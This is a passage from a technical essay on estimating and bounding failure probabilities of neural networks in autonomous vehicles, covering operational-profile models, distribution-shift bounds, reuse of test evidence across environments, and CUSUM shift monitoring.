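| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
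| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For the normally trained digit classifier, the estimate is a fiftieth of the test error and less than a tenth of the 0.0051 error on the training images. For comparison, Dong and colleagues averaged the cell errors with equal weights and report that this average was higher than the test error. Weighting by density therefore lowered the result by a factor of about fifty or more. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to a very uneven distribution of inputs. If the images are an operational sample, however, the equally weighted average is the one that matches operational frequencies.

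The estimate for normally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers is nearly four times the test error, probably because the method samples each ball by changing every pixel value independently by up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 grey levels. Few cameras produce noise that strong, so the estimate includes many failures on images that would hardly ever occur. Neither dataset has a real operational distribution, so nobody can determine the right figure.

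The stated uncertainty is also too small when the weights are uneven, because the variance formula divides by *k* − 1 regardless of the weights. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, *k* weighted balls are equivalent to only about 0.32*k* equally weighted ones with the digit model's eight variables, and about 0.1*k* with the sixteen used for photographs. The formula also ignores errors in the density and in the individual cell estimates, on the assumption that the choice of balls is the main source of uncertainty.

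### The vehicle studies

The underwater vehicle has to inspect equipment in a simulated tank without hitting it. Its network detects six kinds of object, including pipes, gas tanks and the vehicle's docking cage. Dong and colleagues first used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to trace how a misclassification could lead to a collision. The failure probability from the cell model is then one input to the tree.

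They count as a demand only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, which sensibly avoids treating successive frames as independent. They leave tracking the object in later frames, its position and the timing of the detection to separate analyses that they have not yet developed.

They also removed images with more than one object before estimating r, because such images have no single correct label. The result therefore applies only to images with one object. If a fifth of operational images showed two or more objects, a bound for all images would have to add 0.2 for them or rely on other evidence.

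The study of a real ground vehicle used a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Dong and colleagues present the failure estimates for both vehicles as curves that settle as the number of sampled balls grows. The table gives average precision on test images, a measure of detection quality where 1 is perfect.

| Vehicle | Normal training | Adversarial training | Largest drop for one kind of object |
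|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 0.917 | 0.854 | Docking cage, 0.911 to 0.715 |
| Ground | 0.988 | 0.801 | One-way sign, 0.990 to 0.520 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability of the underwater network. For the ground vehicle, Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training may have made the network less reliable, because the loss of precision outweighed the gain in robustness. A robustness score alone would have favoured adversarial training in both cases. Combining robustness with label correctness is therefore useful for comparing networks, even if the absolute figures are doubtful.

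The paper makes one comparison with ordinary sampling, using a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors judge how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The model's estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling method but provides little evidence about the labels or weights for images, where the difficulties are much greater.

### The authors' replies and the unsolved difficulties

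Dong and colleagues discuss most of their assumptions. They would keep updating r as labelled data arrive and redraw the cells if r changes much. They think a separate operational dataset is manageable to assemble, because estimating the density needs no labels. They call the vote in empty cells a strong assumption that fails wherever the classifier performs very badly, and suggest detecting such regions or paying people to label them. They expect inputs within a small cell to differ only by noise and so to be evenly distributed, but accept that anyone making a safety case would have to justify this.

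They list five problems that remain unsolved:

- learning the input distribution accurately when there are many dimensions and little data;
- determining the correct label for inputs that nobody has labelled;
- finding out how inputs are distributed within a small region;
- measuring the error in a region efficiently when failures are rare, and reducing the risk from those that exist;
- choosing a manageable sample of regions without bias and with a realistic measure of uncertainty.

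In their view, these problems are easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving. Recordings help with the input distribution but don't supply labels, which appear to be the larger problem in the two-dimensional example.

Dong and colleagues also doubt that any other model for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Plain testing on a labelled operational sample is a strong counterexample, since it requires only independent draws and correct labels. They would reply that their method is more informative because it adds many test cases around each image. But those cases test small changes to scenes already in the dataset, and the failure probability also depends on scenes outside it.

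Later work by some of the same researchers is more cautious. Bensalem and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the model, observe that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees, and aim for statistical ones instead. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) says that how to carry the uncertainty of local estimates through to a claim about the whole system is an open problem. Zhao also warns, in the 2026 paper on language models, that mistakes in judging outputs can create false precision. The two-dimensional example may show such false precision, since its estimate has a stated margin of 0.000008 but differs from the test error by 0.013.

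## When the assumed distribution is wrong or changes

The calculations so far assume that P describes the inputs a car will meet. Let Q be the distribution of the inputs it actually meets. Q differs from P if engineers misjudged how often some inputs occur. It can also drift from P later as weather, traffic and routes change.

A certificate with no inside error holds under both distributions. If the network is right on every input in C, it is right however often each of them occurs. The inside error is then zero under every distribution, and

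Q(F) ≤ Q(U).

A shift in the input distribution can weaken the bound only by moving probability from the certified region C into the uncertified region U. If all of a car's driving moved into a certified cell that it had rarely entered before, the proof would still cover it.

An error rate from tests has no such protection, as Wiesbrock's cat-and-dog classifier showed. If fog doubled from 4.5% to 9% of driving and clear days fell from 80% to 75.5%, the pedestrian detector's re-weighted failure rate would rise from about 0.0013 to 0.0017 with no change to the network.

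If C contains errors, an audit limits only their average rate under P. In the worst case, all of these errors occur in fog, so doubling the probability of fog doubles the probability of an error inside C.

### Limits on the uncovered mass after a shift

If fog becomes twice as frequent, the detector's uncovered mass rises from 0.0103 to 0.000755 + 0.003 + 0.009 + 0.002, or about 0.0148. This calculation requires the new frequency of every condition and assumes that the certified share within each condition stays the same. Engineers who know only roughly how much Q may differ from P need a more general bound.

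The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. Since U is such a set,

Q(U) ≤ P(U) + TV(P, Q).

*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes this distance as the fraction of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 0.045 moves from clear days to fog, so the limit is 0.0103 + 0.045 = 0.0553. This limit is loose because it treats all the extra fog as uncovered, when only a tenth of it is.

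The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) compares the two densities at one input. If it never exceeds R, integrating q over U gives at most R times the integral of p, so

Q(U) ≤ R P(U).

Fog has the largest ratio in the example, at 2, which gives a limit of 0.0206.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q‖P), is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over inputs drawn from Q, in units called nats. For the extra fog, it is 0.09 ln 2 + 0.755 ln(0.755/0.80), or about 0.0187. Merging inputs into larger groups cannot increase the divergence. If we keep only the two groups C and U, and write a for P(U) and b for Q(U), then

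b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ D(Q‖P).

The largest b that satisfies this inequality is the limit on Q(U), about 0.035 here. Multiplying the density by b/a throughout U and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) throughout C always gives a distribution that reaches this limit. The worst case therefore depends only on P(U), not on the shape of U. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that this holds for a family of divergences.

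| What engineers know about the shift | Value | Limit on Q(U) | Limit if P(U) were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequency of every condition | Fog 0.09, clear day 0.755 | 0.0148 | At most 0.000002 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 2 | 0.0206 | 0.000002 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.0187 nats | 0.0352 | 0.0027 |
| Total variation distance | 0.045 | 0.0553 | 0.0450 |

The last column shows which limits are useful for rare failures. The ratio limit shrinks as P(U) does, but the total variation limit stays at or above 0.045 no matter how much of the domain engineers certify.

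### Small divergences and rare events

Even a small divergence can allow a rare event to become much more probable. If P(U) is one in a million and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, Q(U) can be as high as about 1.6 in 1,000. At that limit, uncovered inputs are about 1,570 times as common under Q as under P, and every other input is 0.16% rarer. The divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio of Q to P, and uncovered inputs are still too rare to affect that average much.

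Keeping Q(U) below one in a million for every such distribution would require P(U) to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹, which no certificate or test could establish.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues study divergences that penalise large ratios more heavily. One of them is half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1, taken over P. If it is at most ρ, the limit becomes

Q(U) ≤ a + √(2ρa(1 − a)).

With ρ = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 1.4 in 10,000, roughly a tenth of the Kullback–Leibler limit. Keeping Q(U) below one in a million would still require a P(U) of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Showing this by testing alone would take about 60 billion tests without a failure. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove a similar result for learning. For this divergence and a fixed ρ, the number of training examples needed to reach a small error ε grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, even when a perfect classifier exists.

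*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) uses another family, the Rényi divergences, so that engineers can specify which changes in the tail to allow. This seems the right approach, but engineers need to know something about the tail, where data are scarcest.

If an event has probability zero under P, the ratio limit and any finite bound on these divergences keep it at zero under Q. For example, if P includes no electric scooters, neither does Q. Total variation does allow new events, because the probability that moves can go to any event.

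One can combine the two ideas. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) bounds an event's true probability by a multiple of its probability under a simpler reference distribution, plus a leftover term. In the notation here, suppose the ratio stays below R except on inputs with a total probability of at most ε under Q. Then

Q(U) ≤ R P(U) + ε.

If up to 0.1% of driving might be of a kind the model leaves out, the bound on failure probability with the extra fog becomes 0.0206 + 0.001 = 0.0216. The bound can't be smaller than the amount added for omitted driving, so a target failure probability of one in a million requires that less than a millionth of driving be of a kind the model leaves out.

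#### Ranges for each condition

For driving conditions, a range for each frequency is usually easier to state than a divergence. In *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013) set such ranges for software whose future use is uncertain, then choose which modules to test by the worst case within them. Suppose night could make up at most 20% of the detector's driving, fog 9% and low sun 1%, while clear days make up at least 70%. The worst mix puts all four at these limits and gives an uncovered mass of 0.0177.

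Such a mix may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that night, fog and low sun all reach their highest frequencies together. Cao and colleagues also consider an ellipsoid, which lets one frequency deviate a lot only if the others deviate less. An ellipsoid whose half-widths equal these deviations raises the uncovered mass by about 0.0045 instead of 0.0074. The right shape depends on how the conditions vary together, which a few years of weather records can help determine.

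The limits above treat U as a block in which every input fails. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, instead bound a network's average behaviour over every input distribution in a stated set. In one experiment, they added noise of unknown distribution to images, assuming only that its tails were no heavier than a normal distribution's. They then calculated a guaranteed minimum for how well a network could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The minimum was 23%, compared with 5% for earlier methods. This is still worse than guessing, and it covers noise around given images rather than a change in what a car encounters.

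### When every input moves a little

Local certificates do absorb one kind of shift completely. Suppose that, after the change, each original input X becomes X′, which differs from X by at most r and has the same correct label. If a certificate proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius r around X, then X′ lies in that ball and the network labels it correctly. A failure on X′ is possible only if X had no such certificate. Hence

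Q(F) ≤ P(X has no correct certificate of radius r).

The only thing engineers need to know about the change is that the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most r. This means that one can pair inputs from the two distributions so that no pair is more than r apart. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives this condition formally.

Computing certificates is useful when the images may change, because the resulting bound on the failure probability still holds after any change that moves every image by at most the certified radius. In the earlier comparison, this bound was 0.105, looser than the 0.012 from testing alone, but the testing bound applies only while the images stay as they were. The certificate method uses the sample only to estimate how many images have a certificate, so new images do not have to resemble the sampled ones.

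A better argument could not improve much on this limit. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves that the highest error rate over all such changes equals the share of original inputs with a misclassified point within r. Lowering the limit would require a better verifier or a more robust network.

If engineers know only the average movement, μ, at most a share μ/r of inputs can move further than the radius r. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) therefore adds μ/r to the risk. With a radius of 8 grey levels and an average movement of 0.4, the upper limit on risk rises from 0.105 to 0.155. A target of one in a million would require an average movement below a millionth of the radius.

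For outputs that change gradually, a bound on the slope works better. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) multiplies a proven bound on how fast the loss changes by the average distance the inputs move. In the toy steering network, changing both brightness values by at most 0.01 changes the command by at most 0.004. If the average change in brightness is 0.01, the average command therefore changes by at most 0.004. But a failure probability depends on how often the command crosses its limit, and a small average change can still push many commands across it.

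#### Which real changes qualify

For images, few shifts in the input distribution keep every pixel's change within the usual certified radius of 8 grey levels. Brightening an image by 3% changes a white pixel by 7.65 levels, but brightening it by 4% exceeds the radius. Tilting the camera enough to move the picture by one pixel can change the values along a lane marking by 100 levels.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) avoids some of this by measuring movement by the size of the transformation, such as a change in hue, brightness or saturation, instead of pixel by pixel. The guarantee covers shifts with a bounded average size, and the classifier has to work on randomly transformed copies of each image. The original result is already practical for a controller that receives speeds and distances, because a sensor that reads up to 0.5 m/s too high moves every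 input by at most 0.5 m/s.

The result covers only shifts in which each new image is a slightly altered version of an original. This excludes images with new objects, such as electric scooters, and images from a new city, whose junctions and signs have no nearby original. It also excludes doubling the share of foggy images, since some clear images would have to turn into foggy ones. The labels must also stay the same. If a country changes what a road marking means, the images stay identical but the certified answers become wrong.

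### Tests from one profile, operation in another

Tests outside the certified set raise the same problem, because a shift changes both the size of U and the mix of inputs in it. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows how to correct for this when a system has passed all its tests. The paper applies the correction to nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. The one at Sizewell B in England was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³.

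Suppose class i has nᵢ tests, an unknown failure probability qᵢ and an operational frequency pᵢ. The chance of passing every test is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At confidence 1 − α, we can therefore rule out any values for which Σ nᵢqᵢ exceeds ln(1/α), and

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If each class occurs as often in testing as in operation, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. Otherwise the limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of operational frequency to test frequency. This applies the earlier likelihood ratio limit to test evidence.

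For the pedestrian detector, 10,000 tests in the original proportions give a limit of 0.0003, which rises to 0.0006 if fog becomes twice as common. This limit is tighter than the sum of separate 3/n limits for the four conditions, because the network could not have had a high failure probability in every condition and still passed all the tests. The formula holds for every operational profile at once, so engineers can recalculate the limit for a new profile without repeating the tests.

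The same correction works when engineers test only uncovered inputs. In the example, 149 tests bounded the failure share in U at 2%, which made the outside term about 0.0002. Doubling the frequency of fog raises its share of the uncovered inputs from 44% to 61%, so the bound rises from 2% to 2.8%. Because the uncovered mass also grows, the outside term exactly doubles, to about 0.0004.

Rare classes cause the largest corrections. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, where one class has only six tests. If the tests match operation, the upper limit on failure probability is 0.001. If the six-test class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the formula gives a limit of 0.051, the same as for 59 tests that match operation. An exact calculation gives 0.040.

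Extra tests can prevent most of this. Adding 300 tests in the rare class keeps the limit at 0.0022 after the same shift. Adding 300 in every class, which is 50% more testing overall, keeps it at 0.001 as long as no class's frequency rises by more than 0.1. If the four driving conditions could occur in any mix, engineers would need about 3,000 tests in each, or 12,000 in total, to support a limit of 0.001.

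These corrections assume that the failure probability within each class stays the same. Denser fog would break that assumption even if fog occurred just as often. A class with no tests has no useful limit on its failure probability.

### Carrying evidence into a new environment

A company that has driven safely in one city would like to count those miles as evidence of safety in the next. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change or expansion of the operating area can weaken predictions based on past data. But discarding the old miles altogether seems wasteful if the new city is probably no harder to drive in.

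*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that is tested in City A and then moved to City B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the probability of a fatality per mile is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the figure for human drivers in the United States in 2013. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the probability in City A is at most a hundredth of that figure. About 69 million miles there without a fatality are then enough to reach 95% confidence. The number of further miles needed in City B depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A.

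| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt requires more than a quarter as many miles as the original assessment. At 80%, City B needs far more miles than City A did, because the strong initial belief in the car's safety applied only to City A. If engineers can justify the same belief for City B directly, starting afresh takes less driving.

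Many more miles in City A can even make things worse. They gradually rule out the possibility that the car is inadequate in both cities, which leaves the possibility that it is nearly perfect in A and inadequate in B. Miles in A can't provide evidence against that.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to one city in two seasons. Their assessor is 80% confident for each season that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a confidence of 0.844 in this bound, which rises to about 0.899 when 1,000 winter scenarios are added. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

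However, the published figures do not appear to be worst cases. With no winter evidence, a prior that puts 80% probability on 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³ satisfies the stated beliefs and gives 0.827. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, another permitted prior gives 0.847. That prior includes a 10% chance that the car is almost perfect in winter but just misses the target in summer.

The 90% also needs support. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on adverse scenarios falling from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. But failures can become more likely even as adverse conditions become less common, if the more dangerous conditions make up a larger share of them. Suppose fog falls from 4.5% to 2% of the pedestrian detector's driving while low sun rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Their combined share falls from 5% to 3.5%, but the failure probability rises from about 0.0013 to 0.0014 because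 the detector fails four times as often in low sun as in fog.

Good records make such comparisons easier. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging decisions by operational slice, such as dry urban driving by day at 10 to 15 m/s with a particular software version. They also describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company expands its service in stages and uses each stage's safe operation to justify the next. Expanding in stages limits the harm if the new environment turns out to be worse.

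### The car changes its own inputs

A distribution can shift even if nothing outside the car changes, because the car's own steering and braking affect its later inputs.

Suppose certificates cover every position within 0.4 m of the lane centre. In logs of human driving, the car's offset from the centre is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so about 6 in 100,000 positions are uncovered. If the standard deviation is 0.15 m when the network drives, about 770 in 100,000 are uncovered, roughly 120 times as many.

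Other road users also react to the car. Drivers cut in more often when it leaves long gaps, and pedestrians who learn that it always stops may step out more often. Recordings of human drivers contain neither effect.

He and colleagues therefore write the scenario distribution as a function of the behaviour of both the system and its environment, and divide the environment's variables into two kinds. Naturalistic variables, such as weather, have distributions that hardly depend on the system, so engineers can estimate them from recordings. Adversarial variables depend strongly on the system. For these, He and colleagues assume the worst behaviour within limits set by law, regulation and knowledge of the domain. Their main example is people who interact with the system, some of whom may try to defeat its safety measures.

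A worst-case analysis needs no input distribution, but its result depends entirely on the limits it places on the inputs. In the earlier cut-in example, the car meets five cut-ins an hour, and the 0.4% that leave a gap of less than two seconds are uncovered, which gives 0.02 uncovered cut-ins an hour. If other drivers may choose any gap, the analysis has to count all five as uncovered, but it would count none if engineers could justify a minimum gap of two seconds. Drivers do break such limits, so the bound has to include the probability that they do.

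He et al. put most background traffic in the naturalistic group, arguing that its parameters do not depend on the system. That assumption is reasonable for how fast people drive on an empty motorway, but much less so for how they merge in front of a cautious car.

Proofs about whole journeys are less affected by feedback from the network's outputs to its later inputs. The underwater vehicle study by Dong, Zhao and colleagues covers every path from a given start, so it needs only the distribution of starting states. Where such a proof is impossible, engineers have to measure the input distribution while running the network that will be in service, and measure it again after each major update.

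### Detecting a change

If engineers cannot predict a shift in the input distribution, they can still watch for one during operation by counting how often each condition occurs and how many inputs fall outside the certified regions. How long it takes to detect a shift depends on its size and on how many false alarms they accept.

A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score to which each demand adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ln(q(x)/p(x)). The score resets to zero whenever it would become negative. If the monitor is set to detect a doubling in the probability of fog, each fog demand adds 0.69, each clear-day demand subtracts 0.058, and other demands leave the score unchanged. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

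*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. If engineers accept one false alarm in every γ demands on average, the shortest possible delay is about

ln γ / D(Q‖P).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language models, gives the intuition that each observation adds D(Q‖P) nats of evidence on average, and an alarm requires ln γ nats. The table is calculated for one false alarm per million demands and a car that meets twenty pedestrians an hour.

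| Change | Divergence per demand | Demands until alarm | Hours for one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog doubles; monitor records the condition | 0.0187 | 740 | 37 |
| Fog doubles; monitor records only whether an input is in C | 0.00086 | 16,000 | 800 |
| Uncovered mass rises from 1 in a million to 1.6 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 69 |
| Uncovered mass rises from 1 to 2 in a million | 0.0000004 | 36 million | 1.8 million |

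Recording the condition detects extra fog about twenty times faster than counting uncovered inputs. Counting uncovered inputs is still worthwhile because it can reveal changes that no list of conditions includes. It also detects the extreme shift that a divergence of 0.01 nats permits, typically after two or three uncovered inputs. But to detect a doubling of a very small uncovered mass, even a fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive non-stop for about 75 days.

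These delays assume independent demands. If fog lasts for whole drives, detection could take something like 740 drives instead of 740 demands. CUSUM also has to be designed for a particular Q, and a monitor that covers many possible shifts will be slower. Until the monitor detects the shift, the car keeps driving under a bound that no longer holds.

If fog makes up 9% of driving in the winter half of the year and none in the summer half, the annual average is 4.5% and the annual uncovered mass is 0.0103. With the annual average as its baseline, the monitor would raise an alarm every autumn. The uncovered mass would be 0.0148 in winter and 0.0058 in summer, so a separate bound for each season is more informative.

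After an alarm, engineers have to update the frequencies and perhaps test more. Haensel and colleagues propose a loop in which all the cars report what they encounter, and the manufacturer recalculates the risk and runs extra tests where they reduce the risk most. The fleet's combined reports reveal a change much sooner than one car's would. But their update adds new counts to old ones, which can hide a local change. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 demands, 4.5% of them in fog, and then records 10,000 in a new city, 20% of them in fog, the pooled estimate is only 5.9%, although cars in the new city need a bound based on 20%.

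Detecting that the correct answers have changed, or that the network has become worse within a condition, requires labelled samples from current operation. Counting how often each condition occurs will not reveal either change.

### Shifts that have not happened yet

Every bound on Q(U) requires a value for the size of the shift, but there are no data from Q before the change happens. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* allows engineers either to prescribe this value as a design requirement or to calculate an upper confidence bound on it from data.

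If the size of the shift is limited by a prescribed number, the bound holds only for shifts within that limit. The detector's uncovered mass is at most 0.0206 if no input's density more than doubles, but whether that condition will hold in operation is a separate claim. For named conditions, the limit can be made an operating rule, such as pausing the service if fog exceeds 9% of driving over some period, though monitoring would still detect the excess only after a delay.

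Past changes give some evidence of how far the distribution can shift. Suppose fog was never more than twice as frequent as usual in any of the last ten years. If next year is comparable to those ten, the chance that it is foggier than all of them is one in eleven. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 comparable years, and a changing climate makes old years less comparable. Similarly, a company that has expanded to five cities has five examples of how far a new city can differ from the forecast.

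He et al. suggest estimating the ratio between the real and modelled densities from samples. This works where both samples are plentiful, but a bound on rare failures depends on regions where they are sparse. If 10,000 inputs from the old city and 10,000 from the new one include none from a certain region, its probability could still be one in a billion in the old city and one in 5,000 in the new one. That ratio of 200,000 would be consistent with both samples.
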